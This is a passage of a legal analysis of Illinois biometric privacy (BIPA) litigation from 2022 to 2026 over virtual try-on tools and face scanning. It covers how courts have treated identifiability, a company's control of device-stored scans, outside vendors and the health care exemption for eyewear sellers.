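No attorney general appears to have brought a case in 2025 or 2026 over the face data that a filter or virtual try-on tool collects. The closest is a group of August 2026 settlements with Meta over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. The claims arose under consumer protection and federal child privacy law, not biometric statutes, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

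The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta said it would block teenagers from "extreme makeup filters" and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. This restriction depends on how a filter changes a teenager's appearance and does not limit how the software measures her face, so a cat-ears effect that uses the same mesh can remain available.

ZwillGen predicted in 2024 that CUBI would lead to few cases, mostly against large companies and with large settlements. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, complained at the time that states were bringing too few privacy cases of any kind. The 2026 exemption makes a Texas case over a filter even less likely, so companies that make filters or try-on tools face most of their legal risk from private plaintiffs in Illinois.

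## 2022 to 2026: Does a virtual try-on scan count as face geometry?

Cosmetics companies sued under BIPA over virtual try-on tools tend to argue that the law covers only data that can identify a person, and that their tools measure a face just to put the lipstick in the right place. Shoppers reply that BIPA explicitly lists a "scan of hand or face geometry." They also argue that a seller can identify them by linking the scan to a name, an email address or a customer account.

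Federal judges in Chicago have ruled both ways since 2022 on whether a virtual try-on scan counts as face geometry. Most were ruling on motions to dismiss, before either side had produced evidence about the software.

### "Identifier" and "information"

The shoppers' best textual argument is that BIPA's definition of biometric information includes the words "used to identify an individual", but its definition of biometric identifiers does not. When lawmakers include a condition in one definition and omit it from a neighboring one, courts normally assume the omission was deliberate.

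Sellers answer that the word "identifier" already requires that a scan be able to identify someone. They also point out that face geometry is listed alongside fingerprints, voiceprints and iris scans, which all differ from one person to the next.

The extra words in the other definition still have a purpose under the sellers' reading. A face scan could count as an identifier if someone could use it to identify a person, while data derived from the scan would count only if someone had actually used it that way. A federal judge in southern Illinois drew roughly this line in 2020, in a suit over Apple's Photos app.

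Companies have had less success arguing that plaintiffs must allege their data was actually used for identification. Lytx, which supplies video monitoring to trucking firms, made that argument against a driver, and the same southern Illinois court rejected it in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, according to the law firm Troutman. For try-on tools, it remains unsettled whether BIPA requires any ability to identify a person and, if so, whether that ability must come from the scan itself or can come from other information the seller has.

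### Passport photos and the first try-on dismissals

The rule that first helped cosmetics companies came from a case about passport photos. It requires customers to allege that the company could connect a face scan to their identity. Customers of the pharmacy chain CVS alleged that its stores scanned their faces when staff took the pictures. In December 2022 Judge Gettleman dismissed the claim because they had not said that they gave CVS identifying details such as a name or address. The customers amended their complaint to say that they had first typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the store. In May 2023 the judge let the case go ahead, although the alleged scans were the same.

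Judge Mary Rowland applied the rule to a try-on tool in *Clarke v. Aveda Corporation* (2023). Three people had used Aveda's website in May 2020 to see themselves with different hair colours, either on an uploaded photo or through a live camera. They alleged that Aveda had scanned their facial geometry and stored copies of it, but they gave no facts suggesting that Aveda could tell who they were. Rowland dismissed the complaint and let them file another. She distinguished a New Jersey suit against Johnson & Johnson that had survived, because the complaint there tied the biometric data to names and birthdates.

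On 10 January 2024, Estée Lauder won *Castelaz v. Estée Lauder Companies* on the same ground. Four shoppers had used a try-on tool several times on the group's brand websites in 2021 and 2022. The tool, supplied by Perfect Corp., added makeup to a photo of the shopper. The shoppers said that nobody had told them about the face data or asked for written consent, and that the companies had published no retention policy.

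Without needing to dispute any of this, Estée Lauder stressed that the shoppers had never claimed to have given it a name or email address, or to have needed one to use the tool, according to The Fashion Law. Judge Jenkins agreed. She held that the shoppers had to allege specific facts showing that the company could identify them from the scans, "whether alone or in conjunction with other methods or sources of information" (quoted in Polowitz, 2024, *Not Enough in Estee Lauder BIPA Suit*). Borrowing from the CVS case, she called this "the most foundational aspect of a BIPA claim." Perfect Corp. was dismissed separately because it had not aimed its business at Illinois.

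Jenkins gave account information, such as a name, an email or a postal address, as an example of what could supply the missing allegation. Later plaintiffs could use that guidance, and she gave these shoppers until 8 February to amend their complaint.

A different judge might have decided the case differently from the start. In *Kukovec v. The Estée Lauder Companies, Inc.* (2022), Estée Lauder had already failed to get a claim dismissed over the try-on tool at Too Faced, one of the brands in *Castelaz*.

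### A Chicago judge disagrees

In *Brown v. AS Beauty Group LLC*, decided in May 2024, Judge LaShonda Hunt of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois declined to follow the Aveda and Estée Lauder rulings. LaPrena Brown had used the try-on feature on the website of the makeup brand Cover FX at home in June 2022. She alleged that it scanned her facial geometry to find "the shape and features" of her face, then laid the product over the image as she moved. AS Beauty, which runs the site, argued that she had not alleged the data could identify particular people.

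Hunt called this "a closer question" than the company's other arguments but found no support for the extra requirement in BIPA's text or purpose. She reasoned that the legislature listed face geometry because it can identify people, so a plaintiff does not have to show that each scan can do so. On this view, a shopper only has to allege that the company obtained her face geometry.

Hunt's reasoning follows the list of biometric identifiers but doesn't settle what the list covers. AS Beauty appeared to concede that face geometry was a biometric identifier, so nobody argued that a handful of points around the lips might be too few to count as a "scan of face geometry." A seller could accept Hunt's reasoning and still make that argument.

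### A photo fingerprint at X

The next ruling concerned photo screening on the social network X, not a try-on tool. Mark Martell uploaded a photo of himself to X, which checked it for nudity with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The program computes a code, called a hash, for each picture and compares it with the hashes of other pictures to find copies. Martell claimed that making a hash of a photo containing a face necessarily meant scanning the face.

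Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the claim in *Martell v. X Corp* on 13 June 2024, mainly because Martell had asserted, without supporting facts, that the program at issue looked for faces. A program can produce a unique code for a whole picture without looking for a face in it. By contrast, a complaint against the face recognition company Clearview had described software that recorded the shape of the cheekbones and the distances between the eyes, nose and ears.

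This part of the ruling is unlikely to hurt lawsuits over virtual try-on tools. A program has to find a moving mouth to put virtual lipstick on it, which supports the allegation that the program measures the face.

Harjani's second reason, the one sellers cite, was that a biometric identifier must be something that can identify a person. He relied on dictionaries and a 2017 ruling against Google. He also asked how a business could notify a person and get her consent if the scan did not reveal who she was. That objection is much stronger for a stranger in someone else's photo than for a shopper, who is looking at the screen when the tool starts and can tap a consent button whether or not the seller knows her name.

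### Zellmer and the face signature

Four days after *Martell*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court in this line of cases to decide the question on evidence. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and he sued over Tag Suggestions, the feature at the centre of the $650 million settlement. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) sets out what the software did with such a photo:

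1. It looked for a face and cropped the picture around it.
2. It centred the face, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size.
3. It computed a "face signature," a string of numbers representing that image of the face.
4. It compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, and then deleted the signature whether or not it found a match.

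Judge Donato had ruled for Meta in 2022 because he thought it unreasonable to make Facebook seek consent from total strangers. The appeals court rejected that reasoning because Section 15(b) protects "a person's or a customer's" data, and the separate mention of a person shows that the protection extends beyond customers. This part of the opinion is bad for filter makers, since it also covers a friend who leans into the frame.

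Meta still won, because the court held that a scan of face geometry falls outside BIPA if it cannot identify a person. The judges reasoned that an item must be on BIPA's list of biometric identifiers and must also be an identifier in the ordinary sense of the word. They compared the case to one in which a woman had spread chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover to give her a rash. The chemicals met the statute's definition of a "chemical weapon", but the US Supreme Court refused to treat a domestic assault as chemical warfare. The Ninth Circuit also noted that BIPA elsewhere defines sensitive information by its ability to "uniquely identify" someone.

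One of the court's reasons for its narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion. The court reasoned that a broader reading would force Meta to abandon key services or risk perpetual liability. A few pages earlier, it had rejected Donato's similar concern because Illinois courts apply clear statutes even when the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise."

The court then looked at whether a face signature could identify Zellmer. Meta relied on a sworn statement by a product manager, Gary McCoy, who said that the numbers in a signature did not correspond to features such as the eyes or to distances between them, that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers, and that non-users therefore stayed anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer pointed out that the signature could predict age and gender, that Facebook switched on a "recognizable indicator" for each face, and that its records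 included the coordinates of the face within the photo.

None of the three persuaded the judges. Knowing a person's gender only halves the number of people they could be, and the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. The indicator meant only that the picture contained a usable face. The coordinates gave the size of a face but did not identify the person. Zellmer had no other evidence, so the court found no factual dispute for a jury and ruled for Meta.

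The court's conclusion that "face signatures cannot identify" is broader than its evidence. Tag Suggestions recognised people by comparing signatures with templates. Zellmer's signature identified nobody because Facebook held no template of him to compare it with. The court limited its finding to "the record before us," so a plaintiff with better technical evidence could get a different result.

*Zellmer* does not bind judges in Chicago, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that on questions of state law it ordinarily defers to the appeals court whose region includes that state. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that BIPA litigation would slow down a lot if other courts followed the decision, and that appeals courts could split if they did not. The Illinois Supreme Court, whose reading would settle the matter, does not appear to have ruled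 on it.

### L'Oréal

On 27 September 2024, three months after *Zellmer*, Judge Martha Pacold refused to dismiss Morgan Kukovec's suit over L'Oréal's try-on tool. Kukovec had also sued Estée Lauder. Bucher and Edwards (2024) report that Pacold ruled at a hearing, and there is no written opinion.

The ruling is weak authority on whether try-on scans can identify people because L'Oréal barely raised the point. It mainly argued that Kukovec had agreed to arbitration, that she had consented through its privacy policy, and that the software ran only on her own device. Lawyers at Duane Morris said on the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that L'Oréal's briefs only briefly addressed whether the scans were unique to each person. Pacold found that the complaint described a tool that captured facial geometry to locate the user's features, and she inferred that the tool must collect biometric data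 to work. In *L'Oréal Can't Turn Off Try-On Tool BIPA Suit*, Bott (2024) wrote that the court found Kukovec had done enough "at this stage."

That inference moves quickly from "geometry" to "biometric data," the step sellers contest. Still, it shows how much depends on what a company chooses to argue. Tyler Zmick, one of the Duane Morris lawyers, called winning the identification point on a motion to dismiss an "uphill battle." His colleague Justin Donoho expected the point to become the main focus if the case reached expert evidence.

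### Why MAC lost where Estée Lauder won

Because Estée Lauder owns MAC Cosmetics, the two companies' cases, two years apart, looked like a reversal. Fiza Javid sued MAC in a Cook County court on 25 August 2025. At a MAC store in a suburban Chicago mall, a salesperson offered her a virtual try-on of lipstick and lip liner and then scanned her face, according to Bloomberg Law's *M.A.C. Cosmetics Violates Illinois Biometric Law, Class Alleges* (2025). The store's system shows customers live video of themselves wearing the products. MAC's website offers the same live view, or lets them take a photo or upload an old one. Gocher's *Class Action Lawsuit Claims MAC Cosmetics Illegally Collects Illinois Consumers' Biometric Data* reports the allegation that neither the software nor the staff asked for consent.

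MAC made the argument that had worked in *Castelaz*, that Javid had not plausibly alleged that it could identify her from the try-on data. On 4 June 2026 a federal judge denied MAC's motion. The judge agreed with MAC that Javid had to plausibly allege that it could identify her from the biometric data it had collected, according to the passage of the ruling quoted in BeautyMatter's *MAC Cosmetics' Biometric Blind Spot* (2026), but found that she had done so.

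The difference lies mainly in what the plaintiffs alleged about their relationship with the company. The *Castelaz* plaintiffs described people who visited a website, used a tool and left, and they alleged no name, email or account. Javid was a customer with an account. Personal Care Insights' *MAC lawsuit highlights privacy risks in AI beauty tools, says expert* reports that the judge read her allegations together with that account and the other information available to MAC.

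The judge also considered MAC's motives. A retailer that could identify the people using its try-on tool would learn which products they had tried and whether they bought them. The judge treated the value of that information as support for the inference that MAC could link the data to Javid. This inference is generous, because a motive makes a company more likely to build such a link but does not show that it has one, and a salesperson can scan a customer's face at a shop counter without the customer logging in.

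The Estée Lauder shoppers lost in 2024 because their complaint did not allege that the company could identify customers. BeautyMatter wrote that they lost for lack of proof, but neither their case nor Javid's had reached that stage. Javid has only won the chance to prove her allegations.

Javid's complaint also claimed more broadly that computers can use a person's stored face measurements to recognise her wherever her face appears online, and that the technology "continues to mature." If a court accepted that theory, a shopper would not need an account, but she would need evidence about the measurements, which the account theory largely does not require.

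### The name on the account

The account theory has a logical problem that none of these rulings fully resolves. If MAC stores Javid's lip outline in a record with her name on it, MAC knows whose lips they are from the name, not the outline. A shoe size in the same record would be just as easy to trace to her, but a shoe size isn't a biometric identifier.

Sellers will therefore argue that the test is whether the outline could identify Javid without the name. *Zellmer* supports them, since the judges asked what the numbers themselves could reveal and dismissed age and gender as too common to identify anyone. Shoppers can answer that a fingerprint without a name attached does not identify anyone either. Every biometric system works by linking a measurement to a record, and on that view a seller that holds both can identify the shopper.

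The shoppers' answer works only if the measurement is distinctive. A company that links a fingerprint to a name can recognise the same finger next time, but linking a lip outline to a name allows this only if the outline differs enough from other people's and stays stable enough from day to day. A company can also know who a shopper is without having her face data. Amazon records which accounts used its try-on tool, so it often knows who the shopper was, but it maintains that her face data never left her phone.

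### Can software recognise people from their landmarks?

Face recognition research from 1993 suggests that facial measurements carry a good deal of information about identity. Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio programmed a computer to measure 35 features, such as the width of the nose and the shape of the chin, in photographs of 47 people. It recognised about 90% of them. A second program, which compared patches of the photographs instead, recognised everyone.

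Three years later Ingemar Cox, Joumana Ghosn and Peter Yianilos worked with a much larger group of 685 people and only one stored example of each face. They represented each face by 30 distances measured by hand. Their best statistical method found the right person 95% of the time, while simply comparing the distances did so 84% of the time.

These results undercut any claim that geometry without a picture is inherently anonymous, but they do not show that a try-on mesh can identify its users. The researchers worked from still photographs and, in the 1996 experiment, from careful manual measurements. A try-on tool estimates its points automatically on a face that is talking, smiling and turning. Google's 468-point mesh is slightly inaccurate, especially in depth, so it may blur the small differences between similar people. A company that kept many frames could average out some of the jitter,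 but not the network's consistent errors.

Group size also matters. Picking one person out of 685 is far easier than picking one out of the 163,738 Illinois users the court counted in the Amazon case, because a larger group contains more people with nearly the same proportions. Neither experiment gives a court much evidence about 20 points around the lips, which change shape during speech.

The legal categories also don't match the technical ones. Meta's face signature was the kind of data that recognition software compares, but by McCoy's account it contained no facial geometry. A try-on mesh is literally geometry, but its designers did not train it to tell people apart. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, BIPA covers only data that has both properties.

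### The test today and the proof at trial

Most of the Chicago judges who have ruled directly on the point now require some ability to identify people. Under the most recent version of the test, in *Javid*, the company must have been capable of identifying the plaintiff using the biometric data it collected. Wood (2026), in *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit*, described the holding slightly differently, as a finding that the face scans can plausibly "be used to identify consumers." That wording does not specify that the company itself must be able to identify the plaintiff, a difference that could decide a case.

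The table applies the competing readings to a shopper whose lips a retailer has outlined with 20 points. It assumes that the retailer obtained the points, though whether it did is a separate dispute.

| What BIPA requires | Rulings | Shopper without an account | Shopper with an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of face geometry, nothing more | Brown | Covered, if 20 points are a scan | Covered, if 20 points are a scan |
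| A scan that can itself identify a person | Martell, Zellmer | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A company able to identify the shopper, if need be by combining the scan with other data | Clarke, Castelaz, Javid | Likely dismissal | Likely to survive a motion to dismiss |
| Actual use of the data to identify her | Rejected in the Apple and Lytx cases | Not covered | Covered only if the retailer matched her face |

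A shopper can survive a motion to dismiss with one or two sentences about an account, but at trial she would have to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. She may need technical evidence of her own to do that. The plaintiff in *Zellmer* had none, and a single statement from a Meta employee, which he could not rebut, ended his case before it reached a jury.

An expert for the shopper would first need the source code or the program's output to establish which points the software computes and whether they describe the shape of her face or only its position on the screen. The expert could then run the seller's tool on a large group of people, scan them again on another day with different phones and expressions, and see how often software could match the two sets of points. The result would mean little without the rate of false matches in a group as large as the seller's user base. A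 seller could run the same experiment to show that the points don't reliably match a person across scans.

The shopper would also need the seller's database records and logs to show whether it stored the points with her name or could readily have linked them to it. If the seller discarded the points within a second, she would have to argue that the seller was capable of identifying her during that second. The Ninth Circuit noted how briefly Facebook's signatures existed but expressly left open whether creating data and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

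## 2022 to 2026: Who collected the scan, and the health care exemption

A company sued over a try-on tool can concede that the tool scans face geometry and still win. One defence is that the company never collected or possessed the data, because the shopper's phone made and stored the scan. Sellers of glasses have also relied on BIPA's health care exemption.

### Face ID and the control test

BIPA does not define possession or collection, so courts give those words their ordinary meaning. In a 2005 case about a different statute, the Illinois Supreme Court described possession as having control of a thing or holding it at one's disposal. In 2023, in a case about the restaurant chain White Castle scanning its employees' fingerprints, the court said that "collect," "capture" and "obtain" all mean "to gain control."

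The Illinois Appellate Court applied the idea of control to phones in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022). The plaintiffs had used Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock Apple devices with a finger or a face. They alleged that Apple's software captured their fingerprints and facial images and saved mathematical versions on the device, and that Apple owned the software and barred users from seeing the data. The court said this argument "equates the product with the company." It reasoned that the user captures her own face, using the phone as a tool. She could also turn the feature off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple kept a copy on its servers.

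Federal judges in Illinois disagreed about how far this reasoning went. In 2021 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to dismiss a claim over Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. The plaintiffs alleged that only Apple could access the face data or switch the feature off. She held that these facts, if true, gave Apple "complete and exclusive control." In 2024 a Chicago judge dismissed a suit over the face scanning software in Windows because Microsoft's control of the software did not give it control of the scans.

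### Samsung's photo gallery

The Seventh Circuit agreed with *Barnett* on 7 August 2026 in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. The Gallery app on Samsung's phones and tablets looks for faces in saved pictures, makes a template of each face and groups matching pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that users could not disable this, that Samsung had no retention policy, and that it never asked for a release. The court assumed that the templates were biometric data but still ruled for Samsung, because possessing, collecting, capturing and obtaining data all require some control over it.

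The plaintiffs had rewritten their complaint more than once but still did not allege that the templates were stored anywhere except on users' own devices. They pointed out that users could back up photos to Samsung's cloud service until September 2021, and asked the judges to infer that the templates were backed up too. The judges found nothing to support that inference. They were also unpersuaded by Samsung's privacy policy, which said that the company "may collect" biometrics, because that wording did not show that it had collected any.

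To explain control, the court described a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to cast a person's image onto paper for an artist to trace. The artist ends up with accurate drawings of faces, but the company that sold the prism does not control them. The court conceded that the comparison might stretch BIPA beyond its limits and that phones are far more advanced.

The camera lucida comparison fits a phone better than it fits a try-on tool. As the judges noted, someone with a camera lucida may prefer to draw fruit, and a Samsung owner may choose to photograph only landscapes. A lipstick try-on is useful only on a face, and the seller offers it to sell lipstick. The court also contrasted Samsung with businesses in what it called the statute's "heartland," such as the theme park company Six Flags and an employer that scanned hands to track work hours. Those companies wanted the scans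 for their own purposes, and a shopper's lawyer can argue that a cosmetics seller does too.

Even so, the ruling gives sellers a much better defence than they had before. In 2024, L'Oréal failed to get a suit dismissed by arguing that its software ran only on the shopper's device. A shopper suing in a Chicago federal court today would have to give specific reasons for thinking the seller could access, change or use her face data. The judges recognised that companies know far more about their own software than customers do, but they expected plaintiffs to look for clues in patents and other public documents before suing.

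Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), written by a law firm for businesses, advises companies to create and store face data only on the device, send none of it to their own or a supplier's servers, and have no way to access it. The firm says that letting users switch the feature off and delete the data lowers the risk further. It also recommends notices and consent where feasible, even for products that work this way.

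### Apple Photos and the encrypted copy

Rosenstengel's Apple case continued while the Samsung plaintiffs were losing theirs, and the Apple plaintiffs obtained evidence about the software. According to Rijo (2026) in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, the court learned that Apple installs Photos on its devices and users cannot remove it. A neural network finds the faces and upper bodies in each picture and cuts out a "face crop" and a "torso crop." The app also produces a faceprint of 128 numbers, and it uses the crops and the faceprint to sort pictures into an album of people.

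Unlike in the Samsung case, not all of the faceprints stayed on the phone. In June 2026 Rosenstengel found enough evidence that Apple had collected faceprints and "automatically uploaded them to the iCloud Photo Library," its online storage service, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Swift's *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case* (2026) reports that at an August hearing Apple answered that the data is fully encrypted once it leaves the device. Its lawyers argued that if Apple could not read the data, it could not have broken the law.

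Rosenstengel rejected that argument in a 34-page order signed on 30 September, which was initially sealed and became widely known in October. She held that Apple controls the data on its servers if it can lock, move or delete the data, whether or not it can read it. This is a sensible reading of control because BIPA's retention rule is about destroying data, which a company can do without reading it.

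Her order left three other questions for trial: whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the copies that remain on users' devices. Apple had asked for judgment on the whole case but won only on the face crops, because they are photographs, which BIPA excludes. That ruling ended the claims of one of the three classes. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to find Apple liable without a trial. Nobody disputes that Apple published no retention policy for the feature and got no written consent from Illinois users, so if the plaintiffs win on the three remaining questions, Apple has little left to argue about its compliance.

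The claim over copies on the device is the weakest part of the case. Seven weeks earlier the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Rosenstengel, had considered her 2021 decision and preferred the opposing cases. The Apple plaintiffs have evidence, while the Samsung plaintiffs had only allegations, but they will need to show that Apple can do something with a faceprint on a customer's phone. Showing that the customer can do nothing with it is not enough.

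| | Where the face data was | What the user could do | Outcome on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barnett* (Face ID) | On the device | Turn the feature off and delete the data | Apple won on the complaint |
| *Samsung* (Gallery) | On the device, as far as the complaint showed | Allegedly nothing | Samsung won on the complaint |
| Apple Photos, copies on devices | On the device | Not remove the app | Left for trial |
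| Apple Photos, synced copies | On Apple's servers, encrypted | Not remove the app | Encryption is no defence |

These outcomes depend most on where the scan is stored. The Samsung plaintiffs lost even though they said users could not turn the feature off, so the lack of an off switch does not by itself put a company in control of the scan. Keeping a copy on its server probably does put the company in control, even if the copy is unreadable.

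Amazon's try-on suit will test the line between the two. According to the trial judge, Amazon's own program finds the shopper's lips on her phone, which is close to the facts in *Samsung*. *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers Who Used* (Maatman and Zmick, 2025) reports that the court approved the class in December 2025. Eight months later the court ruled for Samsung, and Amazon can now cite that ruling, but the plaintiffs have had experts study the software and do not have to guess where the data goes. When a salesperson scans a customer with the shop's own equipment, as Fiza Javid says happened to her at MAC, the company cannot say that the customer captured her own face.

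### When an outside vendor runs the tool

Many shops license their try-on tools from vendors, so there may be two companies to sue. BIPA's consent rule applies to any private entity that collects a person's data, and it does not limit each scan to one collector.

In *Theriot v. Louis Vuitton North America*, decided in December 2022, Illinois shoppers had tried on eyewear on Louis Vuitton's website with a tool that relied on another company's software. A federal judge in New York allowed the consent claim to proceed but dismissed the claim about the missing retention policy because the shoppers had not adequately alleged that Louis Vuitton possessed their data.

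That result treats collecting and possessing as separate acts. A retailer can help to collect data that it never holds by choosing the tool, putting it on the retailer's page and inviting the shopper to turn on her camera. After *Samsung* the distinction is harder to maintain in Chicago, because the Seventh Circuit requires control for both. A shopper suing there would do better to find the contract between the retailer and the vendor. If it lets the retailer retrieve the scans, order their deletion or decide how long the vendor keeps them, she can argue that the retailer controls data on someone else's server.

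Louis Vuitton also argued, as Facebook had, that the conduct took place outside Illinois. The judge rejected this argument at that stage because the shoppers said they had used the tool in Illinois, so the alleged capture of their faces happened there. A seller cannot escape BIPA just by keeping its offices and servers in another state, although proving where thousands of shoppers were is harder than alleging it.

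Suing the vendor can be difficult if it has not aimed its business at Illinois. The court dismissed Perfect Corp., which supplied Estée Lauder's tool, from the *Castelaz* case for that reason. If such a vendor holds the scans and the retailer does not control them, a shopper may have no company she can successfully sue in Illinois.

A vendor may also benefit from an exemption for its customer's industry. On 28 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled that a company supplying voice recognition to a financial planning firm was exempt from BIPA, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Vendors of eyewear tools cannot use this defence directly, because BIPA exempts financial institutions themselves, while its health care exemption covers certain information. They would have to show that the face data itself was health care information.

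### Why sellers of glasses won at first

The health care exemption covers data captured "from a patient in a health care setting" or data used in treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

Sellers of glasses won three try-on cases in Chicago federal courts by arguing that their customers were patients. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (2024) reviews the reasoning in those cases. In *Vo v. VSP* (2020), the judge used the definition of health care from the federal HIPAA regulations, which includes any service that affects the function of the body. Because glasses affect vision, the judge treated a tool that helps sell them as health care.

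In *Svoboda v. Frames for America* (2022), a separate suit from the one against Amazon, the judge followed *Vo* and also consulted a dictionary. One definition of "patient" was a recipient of "various personal services," which the judge thought fit a person trying on frames online. The judge also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration classifies non-prescription sunglasses as medical devices.

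Delma Warmack-Stillwell sued Christian Dior over its virtual try-on tool for non-prescription designer sunglasses. She argued that Dior profited from the face scans because the tool made shopping on its site more pleasant, according to Inside Class Actions' *Dior’s Virtual Try-On Tool Fits in BIPA Healthcare Exemption, Illinois Court Says* (2023). Judge Elaine Bucklo dismissed the case in February 2023, reasoning that the tool's users were patients receiving health care because the tool helped supply a medical device that protects vision.

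On this view, BIPA would protect a woman who tries on lipstick on a fashion brand's website but not one who tries on the same brand's sunglasses, even if both tools tracked faces in the same way. The rulings also relied on one another, so the position had less independent support than three separate wins would have given it.

### *Mosby* and the word "or"

The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted the exemption in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), a case about nurses who scanned their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets. The court held that the "or" in the exemption separates two alternatives, so information is exempt if it satisfies either one. The nurses were not patients, but the court held that the HIPAA clause can cover data taken from health care workers. It said "under HIPAA" means that treatment, payment and operations have the meanings given in that law.

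*Mosby* widened the exemption for hospitals but undid part of the eyewear sellers' defence. If the clauses are separate, the broad federal definition of health care applies only to the HIPAA clause and cannot help determine who is a patient.

In Macaire Marino's suit against the online glasses seller Gunnar Optiks, the Illinois Appellate Court held on 30 August 2024 that Marino was not a patient when she tried on non-prescription sunglasses with the company's tool. The court defined a patient as someone awaiting or receiving care from a medical professional, and found that no care was taking place. Her being at home did not matter, since doctors now treat people remotely and the setting could be almost anywhere.

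The judges were also not persuaded by sunglasses' status as medical devices. The same low-risk class includes sticking plasters, tongue depressors, bedpans and toothbrushes, and the judges did not accept that a company could scan the faces of people buying those products without following BIPA. *Marino* left in place the trial judge's earlier ruling that the HIPAA clause covers Gunnar's prescription glasses.

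### "Aesthetic, not medical"

William Clements sued Gunnar over the same tool in federal court, where Gunnar relied on the HIPAA clause. It argued that its glasses relieve eye strain from screens by trapping moisture near the eyes and making people blink more, and that this is health care whether or not the lenses are prescription. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case. At the appeal hearing in February 2026, Gunnar's lawyer called it "self-explanatory" that HIPAA covers prescription glasses, and Judge Frank Easterbrook objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eyewear Privacy Dispute Raises Loper Bright Question at Argument* (2026).

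Easterbrook's opinion in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* revived the suit on 10 July 2026. He objected that the trial judge had assumed that the glasses work, a factual claim that Gunnar should have to prove. More important for other sellers, he distinguished the purpose of the glasses from the purpose of the try-on tool. BIPA exempts information collected *for* treatment, but Gunnar itself said that it used the face data to show customers how the frames would look. That purpose seemed to him "aesthetic, not medical," even if the glasses served a medical one.

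He allowed that good-looking glasses can help treatment because people are more likely to wear them. But that reasoning applies only to glasses someone needs for a medical reason, and Gunnar claimed the exemption for everything it sold. He wrote that five-dollar sunglasses from the corner drug store are not medical treatment. Under the federal regulations, selling a medical device is health care only if it is prescribed.

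Easterbrook also read the words "under HIPAA" to imply that a company must comply with HIPAA's rules on consent and confidentiality before it can use the exemption. He suggested that Illinois probably wanted to avoid regulating the same data twice. A seller of fashion sunglasses has no reason to follow HIPAA, so this reading would exclude most of the companies that have claimed the exemption. His reading does not fit easily with *Mosby*, where the Illinois Supreme Court treated the same words as a reference to HIPAA's definitions. Gunnar can make that argument when the case returns to the trial court, because the state's highest court has final authority over what an Illinois statute means.

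The opinion settled none of these questions. Easterbrook wrote that evidence might show that the tool improves the physical fit of prescription glasses in a way that serves health care. A tool that measures the distance between the pupils, so that a laboratory can centre the lenses, would have a strong claim to the exemption. The court also left aside whether the federal regulation defining health care is valid, because neither side had challenged it. Sellers, who used to win on the complaint alone, now have to produce evidence about what the tool is for, which exposes them to the cost of a longer case and to pressure to settle.

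### One sunglasses tool run three ways

Suppose a shopper in Chicago tries on non-prescription sunglasses on a retailer's website, and the tool fits a mesh of 468 points to her face. The retailer gives her no written notice and publishes no retention policy. Assume the mesh counts as face geometry and can identify her.

When the tool runs on the shopper's phone, her browser downloads the program, calculates the mesh and discards it when she closes the page. The retailer receives only a record that she used the tool. It would probably win in federal court under *Samsung* and in state court under *Barnett*, and it could win at the start of the case if she has no specific reason to think the mesh left her phone. Her best hope is technical evidence that it did, for example, that an error report copied the coordinates to the retailer.

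If the try-on tool runs on the retailer's server, the phone sends video there, and the server calculates the mesh and returns a picture of the shopper in the glasses. The control defence is then very weak, because the retailer made the scan on its own machines and can keep or delete it. Encrypting the scan would not help. The retailer might still argue that it deleted the mesh too quickly to have collected it, a point the Ninth Circuit left open in *Zellmer*. Otherwise the shopper would probably win on both consent and retention, because the retailer did nothing to comply with either rule.

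**If the video goes to the server of the vendor that supplies the tool**, the retailer sees neither the video nor the mesh. The vendor is then in the retailer's position from the previous version, provided that an Illinois court has jurisdiction over it. *Theriot* supports the consent claim against the retailer but not the retention claim. A federal judge in Chicago applying *Samsung* might reject both unless the contract gives the retailer some control over the scans.

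The health care exemption would probably not protect the retailer or the vendor in any of these versions. The shopper is not a patient under *Marino*, and a preview of how sunglasses look does not appear to be treatment under *Clements*. If the retailer used the same tool to fit prescription glasses and could show that it handled the measurements as HIPAA requires, they would have a good chance of being exempt from BIPA, even on the retailer's own server. The vendor could then claim the exemption too, because it covers the information regardless of which company holds it.

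## 2022 to 2026: Notice, consent and deletion in try-on tools

Whether a company has met BIPA's written notice and release requirements usually depends on a few lines of text and a button. Judges have rarely had to examine that text because companies tend to challenge the claim on other grounds first, as Estée Lauder did in a suit over the makeup brand Too Faced.

### The pop-up at Too Faced

Morgan Kukovec used the Too Faced website to try on several foundations and bought none. She sued Estée Lauder, which owns the brand, in a state court in DeKalb County, Illinois, on 15 February 2022. The company then moved the case to federal court, according to its *Notice of Removal*.

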